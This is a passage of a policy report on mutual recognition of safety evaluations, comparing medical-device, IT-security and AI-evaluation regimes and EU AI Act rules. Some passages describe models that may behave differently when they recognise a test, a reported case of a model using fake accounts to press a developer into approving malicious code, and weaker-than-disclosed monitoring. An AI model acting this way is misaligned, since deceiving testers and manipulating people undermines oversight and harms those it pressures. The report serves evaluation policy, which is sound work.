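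Among the other annexes to the 1998 agreement, those for telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) and recreational boats came into operation. The annex for electrical safety failed after the US workplace safety agency resisted it, as described earlier, and the one for medical devices never got beyond its transitional stage. All the annexes belonged to the same treaty between the EU and the US, so general goodwill between the two cannot explain the different results. The responsible agency's attitude and its existing trust in private laboratories matter more. Before signing anything, governments that want to recognise AI evaluations should therefore involve the institutes that will have to use them.

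Factory inspections are easier to audit than AI evaluations. An inspector in Slovakia and one in Ohio look for much the same things, and a team of auditors can watch both at work. If two AI institutes test the same model and get different results, the auditors first have to find out whether one institute is less competent or the two used different tools and prompts. Joint tests of the same model would therefore have to be a large part of any peer audit of AI institutes.

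### Medical devices: recognition lost to a political dispute

The recognition agreement between Switzerland and the EU worked, and it still covers 20 product sectors, which account for 76% of Swiss industrial exports to the EU, according to the Swiss government factsheet *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (Federal Council, 2026). Under its chapter on medical devices, a manufacturer used to need only one assessment, from a body in Switzerland or the EU, to sell a device in both.

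The EU's stricter rules for medical devices took effect on 26 May 2021. Switzerland adopted matching rules the same day, but the recognition agreement also had to be formally updated to refer to them. The EU refused to update it without a wider framework agreement, which it had been negotiating with Switzerland since 2014 and which covered matters such as state aid and the settlement of disputes. According to Mondaq's *Trends and Developments*, the framework agreement had no direct relation to the regulation of medical devices. The Swiss government broke off the negotiations on the day the new rules took effect.

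The EU saw a connection, and the European Commission's *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021) called the matter "fundamentally a level playing field issue". In the EU's view, companies with full access to the single market should follow the same rules as their competitors, including in areas other than product safety. That position is coherent, but it meant that good inspections could not protect the agreement. In March 2021 the EU had offered to keep existing certificates valid for up to three more years. The two sides did not agree in time, so Swiss certificates lost their validity in the EU overnight.

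About 65 companies held such certificates, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss medtech feels first effects of failed talks with EU*. The owner of one firm with 45 employees lost about a third of his business. Companies whose devices already had EU certificates were better off, but had to appoint a representative in the EU and change their labels.

### What the lapse cost

Before the lapse, the industry association Swiss Medtech predicted in *Trade barrier for Swiss medical devices costs time and money* that Swiss manufacturers would lose about CHF 1 billion in sales over three years. In a study for the Swiss government, *Vertiefungsstudie MRA Fallbeispiel Medizinprodukte*, Eichler, Apreda and colleagues (2025) examined the costs after the lapse. They interviewed 14 manufacturers and 12 importers and scaled their answers up to the whole industry.

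| Estimate | One-off cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Industry estimate | CHF 114 million | about CHF 75 million |
| Eichler and colleagues, manufacturers | CHF 31.5 million | CHF 7.5 million |
| Eichler and colleagues, importers | CHF 39 million | CHF 21 million |

If the yearly costs stayed the same for five years, manufacturers and importers would pay about CHF 213 million in total (70.5 million plus five times 28.5 million). This figure is rough because nearly half of the companies could not or would not give exact sales, and some had an interest in making the damage look large. Eichler and colleagues also had to separate the effects of the lapse from those of the stricter EU rules, which arrived at the same time.

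The costs varied widely by company size. One-off costs were between 0.1% and 0.2% of EU sales for manufacturers with more than 250 employees, and between 2.8% and 4.1% for those with fewer than 50. Large companies often already had a subsidiary in the EU and staff who knew the rules, while small ones had to pay consultants. Two of the 14 manufacturers moved production or distribution to the EU, at least partly because of the lapse.

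Switzerland kept costs down by continuing to accept EU certificates without getting anything in return. The government wanted to secure the supply of safe devices, according to the Federal Office of Public Health's *Medical devices legislation*. Otherwise, Eichler and colleagues note, all 660 or so Swiss manufacturers would have needed two assessments. Instead, only about 50 had to switch to an assessment body in the EU. If A stopped recognising country B's AI evaluations, B could protect itself by continuing to accept A's. Retaliating would double the work for B's own companies and delay access to foreign models.

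The lapse also destroyed expertise. SQS, the only Swiss body that could certify medical devices, lost its EU customers and gave up the business, writing off CHF 2.5 million of investment. Starting again would cost CHF 3 million to 5 million and take at least three years, and SQS thinks it is unlikely to try. An AI evaluator could lose its business in the same way, because few countries have enough frontier developers to support a private laboratory without foreign customers. A new treaty would not bring back specialists who had already left for other jobs.

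The Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, lost its place in 14 EU working groups and its access to information on unsafe products. It now has to investigate suspicious products through importers and representatives in Switzerland, and is building its own database. Eichler and colleagues found no critical decline in patient safety, but did find more work and less efficient supervision. For AI, losing the exchange of information could be worse than having to repeat tests, because a regulator that hears late about a faulty model cannot recall it the way it could recall an implant.

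### The Swiss position in December 2026

Five and a half years later, the EU still does not recognise Swiss certificates for medical devices. On 2 March 2026, the two sides signed a new package of agreements that includes an update of the recognition agreement. The update will take effect only with the rest of the package, as MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026) notes.

The upper house of the Swiss parliament backed the package in principle in September by 29 votes to 15, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package* (2026). The lower house has set aside six days for it in the session that began on 30 November. Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026) reports that one lower-house committee recommends a compulsory referendum, which would require a majority of both voters and cantons, while another prefers an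 optional one, which needs only a majority of voters. What happens to certificates for hip implants therefore depends on a constitutional argument about Switzerland's relationship with the EU.

The new agreement deals with the weakness that caused the lapse. Switzerland will have to keep its rules equivalent to the EU's as EU rules change, and both sides will have to update the agreement regularly. If one of them refuses, the other can go to arbitration. Switzerland gives up some freedom to make its own rules in return for a more reliable agreement.

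AI agreements will need a way to handle rule changes even more than medical device agreements do. The recognition agreement between Switzerland and the EU became vulnerable when the rules for medical devices changed, which happens once in a decade or two. Tests for frontier models may change every few months, and each update would give a government a chance to withhold its consent for unrelated reasons. Countries could reduce this risk by letting a technical committee update the tests and by keeping the previous version valid until the committee agrees. But keeping the previous version valid might mean accepting a test that no longer detects much.

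### IT security: the closest match to AI

Firewalls, operating systems and smart cards are mostly or partly software, and governments worry that spies will exploit their flaws. Many countries test such products against the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408). An arrangement for recognising the resulting certificates began in 1998 with a handful of Western states and now has about thirty member countries.

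An evaluation takes several steps:

1. The manufacturer describes the product and the security functions it claims to have, such as encrypting stored data. It may also claim to meet a protection profile, which lists the requirements for a type of product.
2. A laboratory that a national authority has approved checks the claims by studying documents, testing the product and looking for weaknesses.
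3. The national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate for that version of the product.
4. The other members recognise the certificate, within the limits of the arrangement.

Members also send experts to observe each other's certification bodies. Some countries issue certificates, while others only accept them. The UK, for example, stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still recognises foreign ones.

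Each evaluation has a thoroughness level from 1 to 7. At the lowest levels, evaluators mainly test the product's functions and read basic documents. At level 4 they also study the detailed design and source code, and level 7 requires mathematical methods of verification. A higher level means that the evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, not necessarily that it is more secure. In this respect the level resembles the effort spent on elicitation in an AI evaluation.

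### Why the members narrowed the arrangement

Until 2014, members recognised certificates up to level 4. Since then, they have recognised them only up to level 2, unless the product meets a profile that the members developed together, in which case recognition can still extend to level 4. Older certificates were given a transition period.

The US had pressed for the change. Evaluations at level 4 could take more than a year, so a product was sometimes out of date by the time it was certified. The results were also hard to compare, because the more thorough levels left more to each laboratory's judgement. The joint profiles were meant to solve this by specifying the tests for each type of product. Experts from governments, laboratories and manufacturers write them together, and the early ones covered network devices, firewalls and disk encryption.

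After this change, many certificates no longer counted abroad at their full level, but the promise was more realistic. Members accept basic checks of any product, and more demanding checks only where they have agreed exactly what evaluators should do. Countries could treat AI evaluations the same way. For example, they could recognise simple automated benchmarks fairly widely, but recognise a test for help with biological weapons only once they had agreed on the tasks, the elicitation and the amount of effort. A general promise to accept "a thorough red-teaming exercise" would repeat the mistake the members corrected in 2014.

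A smaller European group went further by recognising certificates for smart cards and similar devices at the higher levels too. The members' authorities, laboratories and manufacturers shared attack methods in a closed working group, so the laboratories could look for the same weaknesses without publishing them. This is an encouraging precedent for dangerous-capability tests because it suggests that countries can agree on sensitive methods if the group is small, the subject is narrow and the same specialists meet regularly.

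### National security and the limits of the promise

The Common Criteria arrangement leaves governments a lot of freedom. A member may decline to recognise a certificate if it is considering using the product to protect classified information. The arrangement is also not legally binding, so a manufacturer cannot sue a member that ignores a certificate.

A government can recognise a certificate and still refuse to buy the product. The US, for example, generally requires products for its national security systems to meet profiles approved by its own scheme, so a valid foreign certificate at level 2 may not help a manufacturer sell to the Pentagon.

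The arrangement is still useful despite these exceptions, because most buyers do not handle classified information. A bank or a city government can use a foreign certificate without asking its own intelligence service. For frontier models, however, the exception could cover most of the tests that matter to regulators, and the same model serves banks, city governments and intelligence services. B could limit the exception to particular uses, for example by running classified tests before its defence ministry adopts a model while accepting A's results for general release. This would not work if the danger came from members of the public using the model, as it does with biological weapons.

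Certification can also miss a serious flaw. In 2017, researchers found that some security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated encryption keys that attackers could work out. The chips had been certified at a high level after a close examination. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards until their holders updated them. Recognition let other countries rely on the same evaluation, although it did not cause the error. B would therefore need prompt notice of errors in A's evaluations.

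Product changes also complicate recognition. A Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version, and the manufacturer must either show that later changes do not affect security or have the product evaluated again. Software companies release updates much more often than evaluators can issue certificates. An AI agreement would need to state which changes to a model, its safeguards or its tools require a new test.

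### The EU's own certification scheme

The EU has since built a stronger layer on top of the Common Criteria. Its certification scheme, EUCC, has applied since 27 February 2025 and replaces EU members' national schemes for the products it covers. A certificate from one member is valid in all 27. The scheme has two levels, "substantial" and "high", and bodies that issue certificates at the high level must undergo peer assessment at least every five years.

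EUCC uses the same technical standard as the international Common Criteria arrangement, but this does not guarantee that its certificates are recognised outside the EU. Japan and the US recognise them only within the limits of that arrangement, unless the EU concludes a separate agreement. A French certificate for a smart card can therefore have full legal force in Poland but much less in Japan, even though the evaluation was the same.

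The difference comes from the institutions behind the certificate. EU members have common legislation, a common court and a duty to accept each other's certificates, while the wider group has a shared standard and a promise that nobody can enforce. Layered governance of AI would probably resemble the wider group at first, with closer recognition inside blocs that already share laws.

Common Criteria evaluators have an easier task than AI evaluators because a product such as a firewall has a specification they can check its behavior against. No comparable specification exists for everything a frontier model can do. Even with this easier task, the members of the arrangement found that laboratories' results above level 2 were not comparable enough without detailed joint profiles. AI regulators should expect to need such profiles from the start.

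### Conditions that helped and conditions that did harm

The table applies the experience of the four industries to an agreement on AI evaluations.

| Condition | Effect in the older industries | Possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Helped: the EU and the US recognised factory inspections while keeping decisions about medicines | Begin with a few well-defined tests and leave release decisions to each country |
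| Peer audit | Helped: the FDA accepted EU inspectorates one at a time as it completed its assessments | Have institutes test the same model together, and admit each one when it is ready |
| Duty to accept | Helped: airliners cross borders on their home country's certificate, and EUCC certificates are valid throughout the EU | Require acceptance of agreed tests, with written reasons for any refusal |
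| Lost trust | Did harm: EASA examined US aircraft designs more closely after the 737 MAX | Require prompt disclosure of errors, and let partners suspend one model without ending the agreement |
| Politics | Did harm: the EU stopped recognising Swiss device certificates although the rules matched | Keep existing results valid during a dispute, and provide for arbitration |
| Secrecy | Did harm: Common Criteria members can refuse certificates for products that protect classified information | Limit security exceptions to named tests or uses, and share sensitive methods within a small group |

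## Whether an AI evaluation result holds outside the place where it was made

Members of the Common Criteria arrangement stopped recognising many of the more thorough evaluations because laboratories' results were hard to compare. Governments have the same problem with AI evaluations. Since November 2024, an international network of government AI institutes has run joint tests to learn how much a result depends on how evaluators obtain it.

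### Three joint tests

The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

| Exercise | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | A pilot to compare the members' approaches to testing |
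| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, and cybersecurity tests of Mistral Large |
| July 2025 | Models labelled A to F | About 1,500 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and two public cybersecurity benchmarks |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes described the pilot as a proof of concept. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating the results of that exercise as a sign that either model is safe to release. The third exercise tested agents, which are models that plan and use tools to carry out a task. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the network's largest so far and lists nine participants. The US, which had contributed to the second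 exercise, is not among them.

Each exercise aimed to improve methods, so the numbers are only indicative. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists datasets for fraud and leaks that total 158 tasks, which the institutes used in each of the nine languages. A pass rate near 40% for one model in one language therefore has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

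### What can make two results differ

Institutes in countries A and B may test different systems under the same model name. A company that hosts a model can limit how much text it processes at once or compress it to save computing power. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that different hosts may offer the same model with materially different capabilities. Evaluators therefore need to record the host as well as the model version.

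Settings sometimes affect results too. In the third exercise, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran models E and F on the cybersecurity benchmarks. They all began with ten attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Each institute then varied some settings. Model F became less accurate as the temperature rose, while model E hardly changed. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and changing a single prompt or tool had no significant effect.

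UK AISI repeats a warning from the earlier exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". These findings qualify that warning, because only some small changes have a large impact, and which ones do depends on the model. A standard that fixed one high temperature for every model would treat E and F identically but still underestimate F. UK AISI suggests trying several settings on a handful of tasks before the full evaluation.

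Faulty test equipment can also lower a score. Models E and F ran into bugs in the virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved those tasks another way, but a more reliable set-up might have produced higher scores.

Differences in elicitation are harder to remove. If the institute in A gets a model to break into a simulated network, B knows that the model can do it, provided the model did not cheat or find the answer online. If the institute fails, B does not know whether a more skilled team would have succeeded. B can therefore accept a foreign finding of danger more easily than a foreign finding of safety, but a developer applying for a licence in B will mostly want B to accept findings of safety.

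Results can also differ because of how they are scored. Evaluators often use a second language model as a judge, because people cannot read every transcript. In the third exercise, judge models C and D disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. Suppose human reviewers find that an agent acted safely in 40 of 100 tasks. A judge model that disagrees on 23 tasks, passing 20 that the reviewers failed and failing 3 that they passed, would give a pass rate of 57% for the same transcripts.

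The pass rate also depends on how an institute defines a pass. Seah and colleagues counted an outright refusal as a pass if the user had asked for something harmful, but as a failure if the user's request was harmless and an attacker had hidden instructions in a file. An institute that counted every refusal as safe would have reported a higher pass rate. If A shares its transcripts, B can easily correct for this difference by scoring them again under its own definition.

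Language affects both how a model performs and how accurately its answers are scored. In the third exercise, the pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but this advantage disappeared for some models and risks. In the second exercise, human reviewers found errors in the automated scores for several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. If B's population speaks one of these languages, B has good reason to ask for native speakers to check A's scores.

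Safeguards can differ between countries, and between a model and the product built on it. An institute may switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, while the public uses a version with filters. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use applications built on models, yet much of the research has tested only the models. The joint tests suggest that the difference can be large. In the test of agents, the best pass rate for any language was about 57% for model A and 35% for model B. For a few combinations of model and risk, the highest rates were about 60% to 70%, compared with a high of about 99% in an earlier exercise that used conversations. UK AISI cautions that the models, topics and amounts of data also differed between the two exercises. Even so, a regulator should not assume that a model that is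 safe in conversation will be safe when it can send emails or make payments.

Finally, a model may behave differently when something in the input indicates a test. Evaluators can search the transcripts for remarks about testing, but according to the network's guidance, a model may recognise a test without making any. Measuring this awareness is still an open research problem, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

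During a UK AISI test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of being tested. B can expect similar behaviour when people use the newer models if training was the reason, but the good results may hold only in tests if it was awareness.

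| Source of difference | What a shared standard can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and host | Require evaluators to record both | The host may change the model without notice |
| Tools, settings and attempts | Fix them, or require results for several values | The best settings differ between models |
| Elicitation | Set a minimum effort and require a record of it | A more skilled team may still get more out of the model |
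| Scoring | Use the same definitions, and check judge models against people | Reviewers may disagree about ambiguous cases |
| Language | State which languages evaluators tested | A result in one language may not hold in another |
| Safeguards | Require tests with safeguards on and off | The product sold in B may have different safeguards |
| Awareness of testing | Require evaluators to report any signs of it | A model may show no signs |

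### What the institutes agree on

In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out eight points on which the network's members agree:

- An evaluation needs a clear objective.
- Evaluators should explain their methods so that others can, in principle, repeat the work.
- They should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in expected use.
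- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should describe each evaluation separately.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Evaluators should report uncertainty and test under realistic conditions.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

These principles help B read a report from A, but they do not set a number of attempts, a minimum elicitation effort or a danger threshold. The members also did not settle whether every evaluation needs a theory of how a capability could lead to harm, what evaluators with limited resources should do first, how much information they should share, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test whole AI systems. The answers on sharing and templates will largely determine how much B can learn from A's report.

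NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, described the consensus as preliminary and said CAISI would continue to advocate for rigorous measurement and US interests in the network. A member can therefore support common methods without having decided to accept other members' results.

### What the July 2026 guidance asks evaluators to record

The network completed its guidance in July 2026. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or a language model scores the answers, and addresses evaluators that use existing tests. To make a result interpretable and repeatable, the guidance asks them to record:

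- the purpose of the evaluation and exactly what it measures;
- the model version, the host, and whether safeguards were on, including any attempts to bypass them;
- the version of the test code, the prompts, and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort;
- the number of attempts at each task, the scoring method, and how several attempts become one score;
- every change during elicitation, the reason for it and its effect;
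- full logs of the model's answers and the judge model's assessments;
- the statistical uncertainty and any signs that the model recognised the test.

Under the guidance, evaluators who compare models should always score answers in the same way. They may use different prompts for different models if they want to know the best each can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. Two institutes can therefore both follow the guidance and still get different answers from the same model.

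The guidance recommends that evaluators who adjust their prompts until a model does well report its score on separate tasks, because the score on the tasks used for adjustment would be too high. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for adjustment and the rest for the final score. With 100 tasks, that leaves only 20 to 30 for the final score, and the margin of error grows from about 10 points to about 20. Evaluators need a larger set of tasks to avoid this loss of precision.

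The guidance's main limitation for recognition is its scope. It leaves out red-teaming, most of the problems specific to testing agents, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, all of which a licensing authority for frontier models would want. AISI reports that the network will focus particularly on agents next. The guidance also excludes the interpretation of results, so it does not help A and B agree on what a score means for a licence.

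### An illustrative example: one model, two conclusions

The following figures are illustrative. The institutes in A and B give the same model the same 100 tasks. Both countries treat a success rate of 50% or more as dangerous. The institute in A allows one attempt at each task and reports 44%. The institute in B allows five, counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and reports 61%.

| | Institute in A | Institute in B |
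|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each task | 1 | 5 |
| Reported success rate | 44% | 61% |
| Approximate 95% margin | 34% to 54% | 51% to 71% |
| Conclusion from the reported rate | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |

The institutes reach opposite conclusions, though neither has made an error, because A estimates how often the model succeeds on the first attempt, while B estimates how often it succeeds at least once in five attempts.

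The margins are typical for a test of this size. Canada's AI institute gives a similar example in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, where a score of 83 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. A shared standard has to include a rule for uncertainty, which the two countries have not settled. A's interval extends above 50%, so a cautious authority that required the whole interval to lie below the threshold would refuse the model in A as well.

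If the institutes have kept full logs, B can work out a result comparable with A's by averaging the success rate over single attempts. A would have to run more attempts to get a result comparable with B's, because the success rate over single attempts isn't enough to work out how many tasks the model would solve within five. If every attempt at every task had an independent 44% chance of success, the model would solve about 94% of the tasks within five attempts (1 − 0.56⁵). B found only 61%, which could easily happen if the model solves some tasks almost every time and others never.

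The right number of attempts to allow in an evaluation depends on the danger. Someone trying to break into a network can see whether an attack has worked and try again, unless the first failure sets off an alarm. A novice who asks for help with a biological weapon may be unable to tell which of five answers is correct, so counting the best of five could exaggerate the danger. The Canadian institute makes a related distinction between a single trial and hundreds of attempts by a user who rephrases a question to get past safeguards.

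A and B should therefore agree on the threshold and the number of attempts together. If they chose 50% with one attempt in mind, applying it to the best of five makes the rule stricter, even though its wording hasn't changed. If they agree only on the 100 tasks, a developer could reasonably complain that B had refused a model that A would allow under the same standard.

### Tests that evaluators have to keep secret

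The institutes want evaluations to be repeatable, but some of the most important ones contain information that evaluators cannot publish. ISED identifies three kinds of material to withhold:

- tests that contain detailed information about weapons or cyberattacks;
- methods for getting past a model's safeguards;
- questions that developers could use, deliberately or by accident, to train later models.

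The third kind includes harmless questions. A model trained on the answers may score highly without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The Canadian institute concludes that evaluators need to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce this risk substantially.

It recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and developers. The public might learn how evaluators built and checked a biological test and see a few invented examples. Another government institute could receive more through a secure channel after vetting. The developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

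This helps B if B belongs to the trusted group, but not if A doubts B's security. In that case, B could judge whether the method sounds reasonable, but couldn't rerun the test or check the questions for mistakes. A leak would also make the test useless to every country that relies on it.

Joint testing can reduce the need to send the material abroad. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, from December 2024, describes tests that the US and UK institutes ran together before the model's release. Both had access for a limited period. Officials who did not take part may still have to trust their colleagues' account of such tests.

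### Evidence that developers withhold

Developers also hold evidence that evaluators need, such as internal test results and records of how staff use a model. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined some of it in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. They worked only from an internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after comments from the company and kept its conclusions.

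Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They had less confidence in Anthropic's protections. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official in B who read only the public version could have judged the monitoring more favourably without making any mistake.

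Another METR assessment, published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had extensive access this time, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did this because the information could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had removed evidence, and explain whether its findings depended on that evidence.

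The missing details mattered because the results were close to a threshold. In the public version of its report, Anthropic stated that AI was not yet speeding up the company's research by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

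A committee of the UK parliament then asked Anthropic for the full METR report. The company refused on 4 December in a letter from Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland. White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping the material from the public, but did not rule out giving it to the committee in confidence. Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

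For a foreign regulator, this is the reverse of the chemicals system, because B would receive the evaluator's conclusion but little of the data. B could apply its own, stricter limit to a test score from A, but not to evidence it hasn't seen.

Anthropic's concern is still reasonable, because competitors who obtained evidence about faster research methods could use it to build dangerous models sooner. A recognition agreement could let a few officials from B read the evidence in A under confidentiality rules and report only whether it supports the evaluator's conclusion. B would then rely on its own officials' judgement, which is easier to defend at home than relying on a foreign company's choice of what to disclose.

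### How long a result stays valid

Even a sound result may be out of date by the time B uses it. The Anthropic report that METR reviewed covered models as of 15 July 2026. METR published its first review on 20 October, 97 days after that date, and its second on 5 November, 113 days after it. If B accepted results for only 90 days from the date they covered, it would have had to reject both reviews as soon as they appeared.

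Evaluators can at least state the period their findings cover. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks of AI agents inside four companies, states that it covers 16 February to 16 March. A regulator reading it in December can then ask what has changed since that period.

A fixed expiry date is a crude rule, because a result can become invalid the day after the test if the developer changes the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for organisations that build applications on another company's model. The model's owner may update it without notice, so the organisation can't assume the product still matches the version evaluators approved. A regulator in B would be in the same position if the developer in A updated a licensed model remotely.

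An agreement could instead link each kind of change to the tests it affects:

| Change | Results that B could keep | Results that need a new test |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | None without a check | Capability and safeguard tests |
| The developer changes only a safety filter | Capability tests with safeguards off | Safeguard tests |
| The model gains access to new tools | Tests of the model without tools | Tests of what it can do as an agent |
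| Evaluators discover a better elicitation method | Findings that the model has a dangerous ability | Findings that it lacks one |

The last row applies even if the model has not changed. A model that could not complete a cyberattack test in January may complete it in June because evaluators have found better prompts or tools. A finding that a model is safe therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of changes that would invalidate it. A finding that a model is dangerous can stand for as long as the same version remains in use.

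Repeating every test after every update would be impractical. If a full evaluation takes six weeks and the developer updates the model every four weeks, the evaluators will never catch up. They could instead run a short automated test after each update and repeat the full evaluation only if the score changes noticeably. With 100 tasks, the score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test could miss a real change. Halving the margin would take about 400 tasks, which is feasible for an automated benchmark but not for a study with human participants.

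Somebody also has to decide whether an update is large enough to need a new evaluation. The developer knows the most about the change but has a commercial reason to call it minor. The authority in A could require the developer to report every change and share the reports with B, so that B can ask for a new test before the old result expires.

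## What AI laws and agreements accept from abroad today

A rule about which updates need a new test is useful to country B only if B's law lets its authority use a foreign result. As of early December 2026, no major jurisdiction appears to have a law requiring it to accept a foreign evaluation of a frontier model. Few prohibit this either, because most require no outside evaluation or have no authority that decides on releases. The table shows each jurisdiction's position, using the forms of recognition defined earlier.

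| Jurisdiction | Who evaluates | Who decides | What a foreign evaluation can do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The company or a designated assessor, depending on the system | The company declares conformity, and authorities can step in later | Reliance. Reports from named foreign evaluators would count only under an agreement with the EU |
| EU, general-purpose models | The developer, with outside evaluators under a voluntary code | The developer, supervised by the AI Office | Reliance |
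| US, federal level | The developer, and CAISI by agreement | The developer, apart from export controls | Reading or informal reliance |
| California and New York | The developer | The developer | Reading |
| Illinois | An outside evaluator | The developer, under state law | Possibly acceptance of the report, if a foreign evaluator qualifies |
| Australia (planned) | Independent evaluators | A new regulator, for compliance | Undecided |
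| UK | The developer, and AISI by agreement | The developer | Reading or informal reliance |
| South Korea | Developers of the largest models | The developer, supervised by a ministry | Reliance |
| Japan and Singapore | The developer, voluntarily | The developer | Reading |
| China | The company, using Chinese test requirements | The internet regulator | At most reading |

### High-risk systems in the EU

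The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software for recruitment, education or law enforcement, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling one, a company has to complete a conformity assessment. For some systems it does the assessment itself, and for others it has to hire a notified body, an independent assessor designated by an EU member state.

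An assessor outside the EU can do the work of a notified body only if its country has an agreement with the EU. The European Commission's *Article 39*, from an online edition of the AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, adds two conditions. The assessor needs authorisation, which the EU may refuse, and it must meet the requirements for European notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The evaluators in A would apply EU rules. The 2026 amendments did not change the article.

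The Act's preamble is more encouraging. According to the European Commission's *Recital 127*, the Commission should "actively explore" international instruments for recognition, especially mutual recognition agreements. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself, so another country could not force the Commission to negotiate. The recital also refers to the EU's commitments under the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade. This helps exporting countries because it suggests that the EU sees the assessment of high-risk AI as product testing, which Article 6 of that agreement covers.

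No agreement under Article 39 appears to cover AI yet. The EU's recognition agreements with countries such as Australia, Japan and the US cover only the sectors they list. The gap also affects products already on a list. An Australian assessor may be able to certify a machine for the European market, but Australia and the EU would probably have to add the AI Act to their agreement before the assessor could certify the AI that controls the machine. The lapse of the Swiss agreement on medical devices shows that such an update can fail for reasons unrelated to the assessors.

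### How few high-risk systems need an outside assessor

Article 39 affects fewer systems than its wording suggests, because the Act often lets companies assess themselves. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) identifies which procedure applies to which system, but it was written before the amendments took effect. All four authors work for Germany's accreditation body, which has an interest in outside assessment, although the views in the article are their own.

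| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards or common specifications | The company or a notified body, as the company chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| The seven other listed areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement | The company |
| AI in products such as machinery, toys and medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own rules |
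| AI in vehicles and some other products | Nobody, under the AI Act's own procedures |

Harmonised standards are European standards that companies can use to show that they meet the law. There are some exceptions for biometric systems that police and immigration authorities use. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product already requires a third-party assessment, so outside assessors are common for systems in the products row. However, a notified body can be required in only one of the eight listed areas.

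Suppose a company in country A sells recruitment software in the EU. It can ask a laboratory in A to test the software, use the results in its own assessment and declare that the software meets EU law. The laboratory does not need recognition from any European body. An EU authority may later investigate and dispute the company's evidence, but not on the ground that the laboratory is foreign.

A company in A that sells face recognition software without following harmonised standards needs a certificate from a notified body. The laboratory in A cannot issue this certificate. The notified body examines the company's technical documentation, including its test results, and carries out its own tests if it is not satisfied with them. It can therefore rely on the laboratory's results, provided it takes responsibility for the certificate.

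The Act therefore restricts who may certify a system much more than whose tests count as evidence. Most systems in the listed areas need no licence or outside certificate, so the argument that national licensing blocks recognition does not apply to them. The barrier remains where lawmakers considered self-assessment too weak and required outside assessment. If the EU extended that requirement to recruitment or credit scoring, as critics of self-assessment might wish, Article 39 would affect many more foreign companies.

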